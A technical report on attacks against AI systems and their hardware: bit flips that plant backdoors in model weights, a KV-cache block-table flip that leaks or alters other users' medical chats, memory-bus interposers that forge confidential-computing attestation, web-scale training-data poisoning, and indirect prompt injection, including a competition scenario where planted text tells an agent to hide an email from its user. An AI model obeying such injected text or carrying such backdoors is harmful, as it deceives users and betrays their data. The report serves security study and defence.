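In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues flipped bits one at a time in 19 image-recognition models, testing only a sample of the weights in the largest ones. In most of the models, between 40% and 50% of the weights contained a bit that reduced accuracy by more than a tenth when flipped. An 8-bit version of one small model had no such weights. Limiting how large a value each part of the network could pass on also helped, reducing the share of vulnerable weights in one model from 47% to about 5% without lowering accuracy.

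This study simulated its Rowhammer attacks using bit flips recorded from 12 memory setups. An attacker who knew nothing about the model and could not choose which bits to flip still seriously damaged it in an average of 15.6 of 25 runs. However, the simulation assumed that every flip landed in the memory of the program running the model, which a real attacker would have to arrange.

In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) attacked 8-bit models with real bit flips in DDR3 memory. Flipping 100 random bits in one such model reduced its accuracy by less than 1%, so the researchers searched for the most damaging combination that the weak cells in their memory allowed. Between 2 and 24 flips were enough to make image and speech models no better than guessing. In one case, 23 flips reduced accuracy from about 76% to 0.17%.

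The attack took less than ten minutes, but finding the weak cells beforehand took about five hours per memory bank. The attacker also had to know the model's weights and run an ordinary program on the same machine.

### OneFlip: A hidden trigger from a single flip

If a model's accuracy suddenly drops to chance, its operator will probably notice and reload it. A backdoor is harder to notice because the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a faint pattern in an image. Attackers can plant backdoors by tampering with training data, but bit flips let them do so without any access to training.

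*Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) describes OneFlip, an attack that inserts a trojan by flipping only one bit. It targets the last layer of an image model that uses 32-bit weights. This layer scores each category by multiplying the outputs of many neurons by weights and adding up the results. The model then outputs the category with the highest score.

Suppose one of these weights is 0.75. Flipping its lowest exponent bit changes it to 1.5. This makes little difference to normal images if the neuron's output is usually small, say 0.1, because the neuron then adds only 0.15 to the score. The attacker calculates a pattern that raises the neuron's output to 10 when it appears in an image. The neuron now adds

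10 × 1.5 = 15

to the score of the attacker's chosen category. The same neuron also raises the scores of other categories, but less, because weights in this layer are normally below 1.

Li and colleagues avoided the highest exponent bit because flipping it would damage the model too obviously. Flipping any other exponent bit of a weight below 1 gives a value below 2, so the attack has to rely mainly on the trigger. A suitable weight is positive and has exactly one 0 among its seven lower exponent bits, so flipping that 0 to 1 always produces a weight between 1 and 2.

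On four sets of test images, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and accuracy on normal images fell by 0.06%. The researchers found suitable weak cells in both DDR3 and DDR4 memory. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, 2025) reports similar results for quantized models, with an average success rate of 98.9%.

### ROBBIN: Choosing the flips to suit the memory

Hammering often flips other bits as well as the intended one. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested OneFlip on three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers, using a small image model that was about 90% accurate before the attack. The attack worked well on the module with the fewest weak cells. On the other two, accuracy on normal images fell to 77.7% and 64.2%, and the trigger worked in only 83.2% and 66.7% of cases. OneFlip's near-perfect figures therefore seem to depend on memory in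 which the attacker can flip one bit without disturbing others.

ROBBIN takes the extra flips into account from the start. The attacker first maps all the weak cells in the memory. A program then estimates how each page of weights would change in each vulnerable page of memory, and tests the 20 most promising placements for each page of weights. It keeps a placement only if the trigger works more often and the model stays accurate enough on normal images. The attacker then gets the operating system to put the weights in the chosen places and hammers the memory.

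With this method, the trigger worked close to 90% of the time on all three modules, for two small image models in both 32-bit and 8-bit versions. Accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%, compared with 90% to 94% before the attack. An operator who regularly tested the model might notice this drop in accuracy more easily than OneFlip's.

The flips also account for only part of the success rate. The trigger, a patch covering about a tenth of the image, fools some models without flips. In one comparison, the patch alone fooled the 8-bit version of the smaller model in 62% of cases and the 32-bit version in 49%. The flips raised these figures to 95% and 90%.

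Roy and colleagues suggest keeping weights out of memory pages with known weak cells. This stopped the flips in their test, but those pages made up 7.1% to 60.9% of the memory, depending on the module.

*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) cites work in which bit flips weakened a language model's trained refusals. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes flips that make some language models generate text endlessly.

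### BlockJack: Reading another user's context

In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) left the weights alone and attacked the table that keeps users' conversations apart.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes numbers that it uses again to generate each later token. To avoid repeating this work, the software that runs the model stores these numbers in a key-value cache. vLLM, a widely used program of this kind, divides the cache into numbered blocks, typically of 16 tokens each. For every request, it keeps a list of the blocks that contain the request's context. These lists make up the block table, which works much like an operating system's page table.

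If a bit flips in the block table, the model may read another user's context. Suppose part of the attacker's context is in block 12, or 1100 in binary, and part of the victim's is in block 14, or 1110. One flip in the attacker's entry changes 12 to 14, and the model then uses the victim's text to answer the attacker. Because 14 is a valid block number, vLLM did not detect the error.

The attacker can use this in two ways:

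- **Disclosure.** The flip changes the attacker's entry, so the answer to the attacker reveals the victim's context. In one test, the attacker asked about flu and received advice on stage 2 lung cancer, which was the victim's diagnosis.
- **Alteration.** The flip changes the victim's entry, so the victim gets an answer based partly on the attacker's text. In one example, the victim described crushing chest pain, a numb left arm and cold sweats. The attacker had asked about mild chest pain related to food and stress. Before the flip, the model told the victim to seek immediate medical attention. Afterwards, it suggested acid reflux or muscle strain as possible causes.

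A random flip in the block table is much more likely to matter than one in the weights, because every entry in use directs the model to some part of the cache. To target a particular user, the attacker has to predict the block numbers, which is possible on a newly started server because vLLM assigns blocks in ascending order. The attacker can send extra requests to use up blocks until the victim's block number differs from their own only in the bit the attacker can flip. This method stops working once the server has used every block. A flip may then expose a random user's context or have no useful effect.

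### What BlockJack showed with emulated faults

In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues changed the block table in software rather than by hammering memory. These tests show what happens after a flip, but not how easily an attacker could cause one.

They tested seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families, with 1 billion to 9 billion weights. One wrong entry was enough to reveal the victim's context in all seven, but some choices of block revealed nothing. In one case the model answered only "I", and in another it refused to help.

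To measure the effect on medical advice, the researchers prepared 248 scenarios from real patients' messages to an online consultation service. In each, the attacker asked about a harmless form of the victim's complaint. Five other language models judged how urgent each answer's recommended care was and whether the answer still fitted the patient's question. Depending on the model and the judge, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the altered answers recommended less urgent care while still seeming to fit.

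These percentages depend heavily on the judge. For the smallest Llama model, the figure was 5.2% with one judge and 31.9% with another. No doctors assessed the answers. Most changes were one step on a four-step urgency scale, but some answers dropped two or more steps.

The judges agreed more on what made the attack work. When the attacker asked about a different complaint from the victim's, the answers were about as likely to understate the urgency, but fewer of them seemed to fit the victim's question. When the attacker described slightly more serious symptoms, the share of answers that understated the urgency fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. A service that specialises in one kind of medical complaint would therefore suit the attacker well, because its users ask similar questions.

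The researchers also reproduced both kinds of attack in SGLang and Sonar, two other programs for running language models, again with emulated faults. One configuration of SGLang looks up each token separately, so redirecting a full block takes 16 wrong entries instead of one, though eight were enough to reveal the diagnosis.

### What BlockJack showed with Rowhammer

The physical tests were much narrower. Wang and colleagues ran an unmodified version of vLLM with the smallest Llama model on a desktop processor, using one DDR4 module known to be vulnerable. They made ten attempts at each kind of attack, of up to 90 minutes each. Disclosure succeeded three times and alteration eight times. They counted an attempt as successful if an expected marker appeared in the model's answer, so they did not measure the effect on medical advice again.

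Once everything was in place, hammering changed the block table as intended in 70 of 142 tries, and successful tries took about 15 seconds. But the researchers had help that an unprivileged attacker would lack. They used a kernel module, which runs with operating-system rights, to put the block table on a weak cell, and they paused vLLM while hammering because it competed for access to memory.

Their method for placing the table without the kernel module worked in 36 of 302 attempts. Each attempt took several minutes, and after a failure they had to restart the whole process. They suggest the timing would be easier against services that start a new copy of vLLM when the first request arrives. Other attacks have slowed the victim's program instead of pausing it. The separate steps therefore look feasible, but nobody has combined them into a complete attack by an unprivileged program.

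### The patches for vLLM and Sonar

The researchers informed the developers of vLLM and SGLang on 15 September 2026, and Sonar's developers nine days later. The vLLM team confirmed the vulnerability within a week. Sonar's maintainer reproduced the problem independently in November.

The patches proposed for vLLM and Sonar keep a second record of which blocks belong to each request. Before using an entry in the block table, the software compares it with this record and rejects it if the two differ. An attacker would have to make the same change in both places to get past the check. In the researchers' tests, both patches rejected every corrupted entry and allowed normal requests. The checks slow the model down somewhat, but *BlockJack* gives no figure for the delay.

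These patches do not protect the weights or the cached numbers themselves. Yamamoto and Matsuura studied flips in the cached numbers, which would not change the block table. A provider could also run a separate copy of the model for each customer, so that a wrong block number cannot lead to another customer's data. This costs more because the copies cannot share work.

### Which requirements commercial services meet

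All five attacks assume that the attacker's code runs on the same physical machine as the model:

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Memory | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Brain Damage | Nothing for random damage, the weights for precise damage | 12 setups, mostly of differing vulnerability | Simulated |
| DeepHammer | The weights | DDR3 | Physical |
| OneFlip | The weights and some normal inputs | DDR3 and DDR4 | Physical |
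| ROBBIN | The weights and a map of the weak cells | Three DDR4 modules | Physical |
| BlockJack | The service's settings and how it formats requests | One DDR4 module | Mostly emulated |

Attackers can often get the weights easily, because many services run models that anyone can download. If the weights are secret, the attacker must first steal them or choose an attack that does not need them, such as BlockJack. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes another such attack, which flips a bit in the code that runs the model and so works whichever model is running. BlockJack does require knowing the service's settings, which are easier to learn when the operator uses open-source software with published or default settings.

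Commercial services also let different customers' requests share a cache, as BlockJack requires, and an accident at the internet company Cloudflare confirmed this in 2026. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026) ("GLM-5.3 on Workers AI gave out other people's data"), 155 answers from one of Cloudflare's models could include text from other customers' requests. The cause was a configuration error combined with a bug in SGLang, not a hardware fault. The cache had room for 681,280 tokens, but the service accepted longer prompts. The software also left old data in place between requests, a common practice because erasing takes time.

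Co-location is harder to establish. BlockJack's attacker has to send requests to the service and also run a program on the machine that answers them, but users of an AI service normally cannot run programs on that machine. None of these studies shows an attacker getting a program onto a machine that runs a commercial model. ROBBIN also assumes that the attacker can map the memory in advance and that the model later runs on the same machine.

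Researchers also have not shown that commercial services use memory vulnerable to these attacks. In all the physical tests above, the models ran on desktop processors with ordinary main memory, whereas most commercial models run on GPUs. When recent versions of vLLM use a GPU, they keep the block table in GPU memory by default, so BlockJack would need a GPU version of Rowhammer, which Wang and colleagues did not attempt. GPUThor suggests that this may be possible on some GDDR6 cards, though not yet on chips with HBM.

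In *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable*, Johnivan (2025) reported that nobody had seen OneFlip outside research. But an operator might not recognise such an attack, because the flips exist only in memory and an investigator who reloads the model from disk will find a clean copy.

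## 2020 to 2026: Physical attacks left out of confidential computing for AI

Attackers who want to flip bits in someone else's AI model first have to get a program onto the machine that runs it. The company that operates the machine already controls the operating system and can open the case. A hospital that sends patients' questions to a model in the cloud, or a developer who runs a secret model on rented GPUs, normally has to trust this company not to look at the data.

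Confidential computing should make this trust unnecessary. Its newer forms, such as Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine instead of a small enclave. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and prevents other software, including the operator's, from reading or changing it. Nvidia has added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs so AI models can run on them without losing this protection.

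### What attestation should prove to an AI customer

If confidential computing works, the operator can neither read nor alter prompts and weights. Customers can check this through attestation. When a protected virtual machine starts, the processor records a fingerprint of its initial contents, called the launch measurement, and includes it in a signed report. Customers compare this measurement with the fingerprint of the software they expect before sending their prompts or the key that decrypts the model's weights.

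Verifiers trust the signature because they can trace it to the manufacturer. Each Intel server has a certification key, for which Intel issues a certificate. This key certifies a second one, the attestation key, which signs the reports. Anyone who steals the certification key can therefore certify their own attestation key and sign false reports.

Four Intel engineers describe the appeal to cloud companies in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), which Intel first published in 2021. They write that most owners of such hardware would like to tell customers that "you don't have to trust us to not reveal your data".

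### What the manufacturers exclude

Intel and AMD do not promise that confidential computing will protect against an operator who tampers with the hardware. In October 2025, both responded to TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device plugged in next to a memory module. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the research did not change its "previous out of scope statement" for physical attacks. Intel gave the same answer about the VoltPillager attack in 2020.

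Nvidia's confidential mode depends partly on Intel and AMD. The program that sends data to the GPU runs on an ordinary processor, usually in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. An attack that Intel or AMD leaves out of its threat model can therefore expose an AI customer's data even if the GPU works perfectly.

Intel and AMD leave it to whoever runs the server to limit the damage from a physical attack. Apple tries to do this itself in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers. Its 2024 description of the system covers attackers who tamper with servers in the supply chain or get into its data centres. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, fits a tamper switch and inspects the server again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. It also hides from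 the servers which user sent a request, so that somebody who has compromised one server cannot steer a particular person's data to it. Users still have to trust Apple and the observer about the inspections, because a phone cannot check them.

For a cloud customer, that is the company that confidential computing should guard against, as with VoltPillager. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between the threat model and actual use.

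### Why servers have weaker memory protection than older PCs

The first version of SGX, for PCs, protected memory against hardware attacks. The integrity check that stops Rowhammer attacks on enclaves used a tree of counters, which also detected whether anyone had replaced data with an old copy. The top of the tree stayed inside the processor, out of an attacker's reach.

This protection does not scale well to servers. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel wanted to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, a factor of 2,048. That would take four more levels, because three would multiply coverage by only 512. The tree itself uses memory, and the processor may have to read an entry from every level each time it fetches data.

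Intel removed the tree from its server version of SGX. According to a table by Johnson and colleagues, the new design still protects against software that tries to change data or restore old copies, but no longer against hardware that does so. It keeps data secret from a hardware attacker only if the attacker sees the encrypted data once, and not while the system is changing it. Intel had described these weaknesses four years before researchers exploited them with cheap equipment.

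Intel made a different choice for the connection between two processors in the same server. Johnson and colleagues point out that this link is exposed to attack, so the design encrypts its traffic and detects altered or repeated messages. The connection to memory is exposed too, but fully protecting it would have slowed the server far more and used far more memory.

### Battering RAM: Redirecting memory after startup

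The attacks of 2025 and 2026 use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also controls the server's operating system, which is the usual assumption in confidential computing.

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham disclosed the Battering RAM attack in September 2025. It makes two addresses lead to the same memory cells, so an attacker can use one address to bypass the protection of the other. Some of the same researchers had done this to AMD servers in 2024 with BadRAM, an attack that used about $10 of equipment. Intel and AMD then released software fixes, according to KU Leuven.

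Johnson and colleagues wrote that no hardware could detect duplicate addresses within SGX's protected memory while the computer was running, so trusted firmware looks for them at startup. The Battering RAM interposer evades this check by passing all signals through unchanged at first and redirecting them later. It works against SGX and SEV-SNP, but only with DDR4 memory.

The manufacturers again replied that their protections do not cover physical attacks. SecurityWeek reported that Intel also pointed to a stronger encryption feature and urged customers to secure their servers physically.

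### WireTap and TEE.fail: Reading a key from encrypted memory

In two other attacks, the attacker only observes the traffic between processor and memory. These attacks cause no errors, so they are not fault attacks, but they require the same kind of access and fall under the same exclusion.

These attacks work because the encryption is deterministic. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted version is identical both times. An attacker who knows what a program wrote can record the encrypted version and recognise it later without breaking the encryption.

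TEE.fail uses this to steal a signing key. The signature scheme, ECDSA, needs a new secret random number k for each signature. The program splits k into pieces of a few bits and looks up a precomputed value for each piece in a table. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries. The attacker records the encrypted entries while the program fills the table in a known order, then watches which entry the program fetches for each piece, and so learns all of k.

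A single k is enough to calculate the private key d. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = (h + r × d) / k mod n.

Here h is a fingerprint of the message and n is a public number. The division is modular, meaning that it undoes a multiplication modulo n. Rearranging gives

d = (s × k − h) / r mod n.

With toy numbers n = 13, h = 5, r = 4 and s = 8, suppose the attacker has learned that k = 7. Then 8 × 7 − 5 = 51, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 13, and dividing 12 by 4 gives the private key, 3.

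WireTap came first and worked on DDR4 servers. It extracted the key that SGX uses for attestation, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. SC Media reported in *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* that this took 45 minutes.

The same group then extended the method to DDR5 with TEE.fail. Intel requires at least eight memory modules to run TDX or SGX, but the interposer can observe only one of a module's two channels. Chuang and colleagues therefore identified that channel's addresses and changed the operating system to put the data they wanted there. They also flushed the cache and controlled the enclave's timing to match their recording equipment.

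The researchers attacked a fully updated Intel server and obtained the key that certifies attestation keys. With it, they could sign SGX and TDX reports for software that had no protection. AMD's newest processors hide a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the operator's software, but not from a device on the memory connection. The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL on these processors, even though its code runs in constant time to avoid revealing secrets.

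### Passing Nvidia's attestation without a protected GPU

Chuang and colleagues also tested how the stolen Intel key affected the security of AI applications. They attacked dstack, a tool from Phala Network that helps developers run programs inside TDX and combine them with Nvidia's GPU protection. One of their two test applications was an interface for a language model.

The researchers took an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. With this and the forged TDX report, applications passed both checks while running without any protection. The Nvidia report was presumably genuine, but it did not prove that the GPU was in the machine the customer was using. The customer relied on TDX to prove that, and TDX's reports were no longer trustworthy.

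An operator could use the same method to offer a supposedly confidential AI service and read every prompt. A developer who releases model weights only to attested machines could also have them stolen this way. In both cases, the customer would send the data because they trusted an attestation that should have exposed the attack.

### DDRop: Discarding writes to DDR5

Until 2026, devices that interfered with memory worked only on DDR4, because DDR5's new command format makes duplicate addresses impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, disclosed in September 2026, that interferes in another way, by dropping chosen writes.

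It does so by abusing DDR5's error checks. When the processor sends a write command, the interposer changes a signal so that the command appears damaged. The memory module discards it and tries to report the error, but the interposer blocks the report. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly, so the processor accepts it as current. Unlike WireTap and TEE.fail, this is a fault attack.

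On TDX, the researchers used dropped writes to take over page tables. TDX encrypts the page tables of each protected virtual machine, and only trusted firmware may change them. The firmware first fills each new table with empty entries. If the interposer discards those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker had prepared in that part of memory. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address, much as in the Rowhammer attacks on page tables. Unlike those attacks, DDRop does not depend on weak memory cells, and this step works every time.

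De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated two ways to exploit such access:

- **Reading a victim's memory.** TDX has a debug mode that lets the operator inspect a virtual machine, and a protected setting normally keeps it off. The attacker can only overwrite this setting with random-looking data, which turns debug mode on in half of all attempts. If the attempts are independent, seven are enough for a chance of over 99%. The attacker then copies the memory in readable form and restores the original setting, so the victim notices nothing.
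- **Forging attestation.** The attacker starts a virtual machine containing a backdoor and replaces its launch measurement with that of trusted software. TDX signs a valid report with the false measurement.

TDX has an optional stricter mode, called cryptographic integrity, that prevents the first attack but not the second. In the second attack, the attacker forges the measurement of a virtual machine they own, so the stricter mode does not protect a customer who sends prompts to that machine.

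DDRop also affects SGX and SEV-SNP, although the most detailed results are for TDX. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) calls DDRop the first interposer attack to alter data, rather than only read it, on an up-to-date TDX system. The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publication.

### How cheap the devices have become

Attacks on the memory connection used to look expensive. In 2020, Lee, Jung and colleagues, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, watched which addresses an enclave used, since the processor encrypts data but not addresses. Chuang and colleagues cite this work for a cost of around $170,000. The later devices are much cheaper and can do more:

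| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 | SecurityWeek |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects reads and writes | Under €50 | KU Leuven |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records encrypted data | Under $1,000 | Chuang and colleagues |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | $159 in parts | De Meulemeester and colleagues |

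The figures are not fully comparable. DDRop's $159 is the price per device when building ten, and it excludes assembly and research. Chuang and colleagues consider $170,000 a vast overestimate of what an attacker ever needed, so part of the apparent fall in cost comes from better knowledge rather than cheaper equipment. They built their own interposer with tweezers and a soldering iron, and recorded the traffic with outdated second-hand instruments.

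The research is easy to reuse because the DDRop team has published its circuit designs, firmware and attack code. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, and De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed.

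Unlike Rowhammer and Plundervolt, these attacks still require someone to open the server. Excluding them from the threat model fails in confidential computing for AI because the operator has had physical access to the server from the beginning.

### Can locked data centres justify the exclusion?

The manufacturers have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks. The price of an interposer matters little if nobody can reach the server, and large cloud companies control who enters their buildings and can inspect new hardware. A chip maker has no influence over this. Protecting a terabyte of memory against physical tampering would also slow every confidential program, including those of customers who trust their provider's staff and worry only about hackers.

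De Meulemeester and colleagues answer that confidential computing should protect data even from the provider. They mention technicians and contractors with access to the racks, people who hide devices in servers during delivery, and governments that force a provider to cooperate. The attacker needs only one short visit, and the rest of the attack runs in software. Guards and locks are a weak defence because some of these attackers have permission to enter and others tamper with the server before it arrives.

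Excluding physical attacks matters little to a company worried about another tenant, or about criminals who have broken into the cloud's management software. But a company that wants to keep its model's weights from the provider, or from a government with power over the provider, loses the main benefit it was paying for.

Excluding physical attacks is hardest to defend when servers are not in a guarded data centre. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with their own server if it passes attestation, so any participant with a soldering iron could carry out a physical attack. Chuang and colleagues extracted the master key of one such network, Secret, which had a market value of $57 million and relied on SGX to keep its contracts private. They also broke the protections of BuilderNet, which assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month.

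These users may not have understood what they were relying on. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a news report on TEE.fail, says that Secret Network and another service, Crust, added defences only after learning about the earlier attacks. It attributes this to a lack of clear messaging and says that other users are probably making similar mistakes.

### Possible defences

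After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began checking where servers are located. One method confirms that a server belongs to a known cloud company. A stricter method accepts only specific processors that someone has verified are in a secure facility. Both make a home-made interposer much less useful, but they require customers to trust the company that runs the facility, and attestation was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

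A more complete solution would need new hardware. TechRadar mentions encryption that produces a different result each time, which would stop the recording attacks, and checks that memory contains the latest data, which would detect DDRop's missing writes. Both become harder to provide as memory grows. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with new microcode, so an update cannot add either protection.

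Manufacturers do sell physical protection for other purposes. In November 2026, AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips for security-critical systems, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The announcement shows that AMD sees physical attackers as a realistic threat for some customers, but these chips serve a different market from cloud processors, so it does not prove that AMD could protect a large server at an acceptable price.

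### A similar effect without opening the server

The boundary between physical and software attacks may also shift again. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that requires only control of the server's software. When the server starts, AMD's built-in security processor sets up a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The attacker changes the routing inside the chip so that the security processor's reads and writes go to a device the attacker controls instead of DRAM. The setup appears to succeed, but the real table never receives its initial values. The attacker can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.

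DDRop needs an interposer and prevents a different table from being set up on Intel processors. *Mior* achieves something similar on AMD processors without touching the hardware. A company that correctly assumes its provider will never open the case would be safe from the first attack but not the second.

Manufacturers still use the distinction between software and physical attacks to decide which flaws to try to fix. *SKYFALL*, another attack by privileged software, extracted data from virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, and AMD gave the flaw an official number, according to the attack's website. TEE.fail, a physical attack, also extracted secrets from such machines, but AMD planned no fix for it.

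## AI threat-model exclusions that assume limited access to data, inputs or weights

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models because they rely on the server's operator to secure the building. AI developers and researchers have similarly assumed that attackers cannot write to the training data, type into the victim's chat window or copy the weights. But in each case, outsiders could get that access, or something close to it, through an ordinary interface.

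Some exclusions rest on the claim that an attack is infeasible, for example because nobody outside a company can alter its training data. One cheap demonstration can refute that claim. Other exclusions only make someone else responsible for defending against the attack, as chip makers do with physical attacks. A demonstration can't refute this kind of exclusion, though it may reveal that the responsible party isn't defending against the attack.

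Some AI researchers compare these attacks with older problems, such as running untrusted code or taking over lapsed domain names. The comparisons below with Rowhammer and voltage attacks are this report's inferences from the two histories, not those researchers' arguments.

### Poisoning data without write access

In a poisoning attack, someone adds harmful examples to a model's training data. This may create a backdoor much like OneFlip's, but the attacker never has to touch the machine that runs the model. The attacker does seem to need write access to the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) observed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers assumed this access and studied only what would happen next. They thought this gap might help explain why nobody knew of a real attack on a dataset collected from the web.

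Their first method exploits how maintainers publish many image datasets, as a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. They don't distribute the images themselves because storing hundreds of millions of them is expensive and raises privacy and copyright problems. Users of the dataset download the images from the original sites, sometimes years later. By then, some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the listed addresses.

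In each of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 40,800 images. In a local test, replacing only 1,000 images made a model assign a chosen picture to the wrong category in 60% of cases. The same number made a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. The attacker cannot edit the captions, so the researchers had to pick images whose captions already suited the attack, from domains costing $1,000 in total.

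They also bought six lapsed domains for each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but returned only error messages.

Their other method uses Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. Editors often revert vandalism within minutes, but training datasets use snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month. It copies the articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so an attacker can usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it will copy a particular article. An edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the site. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits, and Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried it on that scale.

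The researchers searched two of the image datasets for signs of earlier use of the domain method and found none. Six datasets now include a fingerprint of every image, which the most popular download tool can check. The check is strict, because even resizing an image changes its fingerprint. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, only 1.1 million still matched in 2023, so a user who kept only matching images would lose two thirds of the data. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints.

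### Why 250 documents can be enough

Studies of language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models are trained on more text, so under this assumption the attacker would need more documents, and the risk seemed to shrink as models grew.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the training data. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

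The largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. A 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length in the experiment. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total.

The pattern also held for a backdoor more dangerous than one that makes a model produce gibberish. During fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves, Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

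These two studies make it hard to exclude poisoning on the grounds that outsiders cannot write to the data. Anyone who can buy a domain or edit an encyclopedia can plant text, and a few hundred documents may be enough. But neither study included a complete attack on a commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives later safety training, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. In one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. Commercial models can also have far more than 13 billion weights, though the trend gives little reason to expect that size alone would protect them.

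Rowhammer and poisoning both let an attacker change data without permission to write to it. Rowhammer needs a defect in the memory chip, but an attacker can poison data by buying a lapsed domain, an ordinary purchase that involves no defect to patch.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Prompt injection means giving a language model text that overrides the instructions of its developer or user. Early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Under that assumption the danger was small, because malicious users would mostly be attacking their own sessions.

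Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointed out that this assumption fails once a model reads web pages and emails. The model receives the user's request and the retrieved text together, which blurs the line between instructions and data. An attacker can therefore write instructions into a page and wait for someone's assistant to read it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this "indirect" prompt injection on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose sidebar could read whatever page the user had open, including text the user could not see. An attacker might also email instructions to an assistant that sorts messages, or hide them in code that a programming tool will read.

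All of this costs almost nothing and requires no technical access to the victim's computer or the model. Greshake and colleagues compared reading untrusted text with running untrusted code. The Rowhammer attack in JavaScript is a closer parallel from hardware, because the attacker needed only a web page that the victim would visit. With indirect prompt injection, the victim may not have to open the page, because an assistant can find it during a search. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, describes a 2025 case called EchoLeak, in which an attacker could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the user.

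### How often indirect injection works

The largest public measurement comes from a competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues organised with several AI companies and government institutes (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). In each of 41 scenarios, a model worked on a harmless task and came across text the attacker controlled. To succeed, the attacker had to make the model do something harmful and, in most scenarios, keep its final answer from revealing this. In one scenario, a user asked for urgent emails. The injected text contained an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

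The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 would be

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, since some scenarios are harder and some attackers are more skilled. Still, successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so attackers did not run out of weaknesses to exploit.

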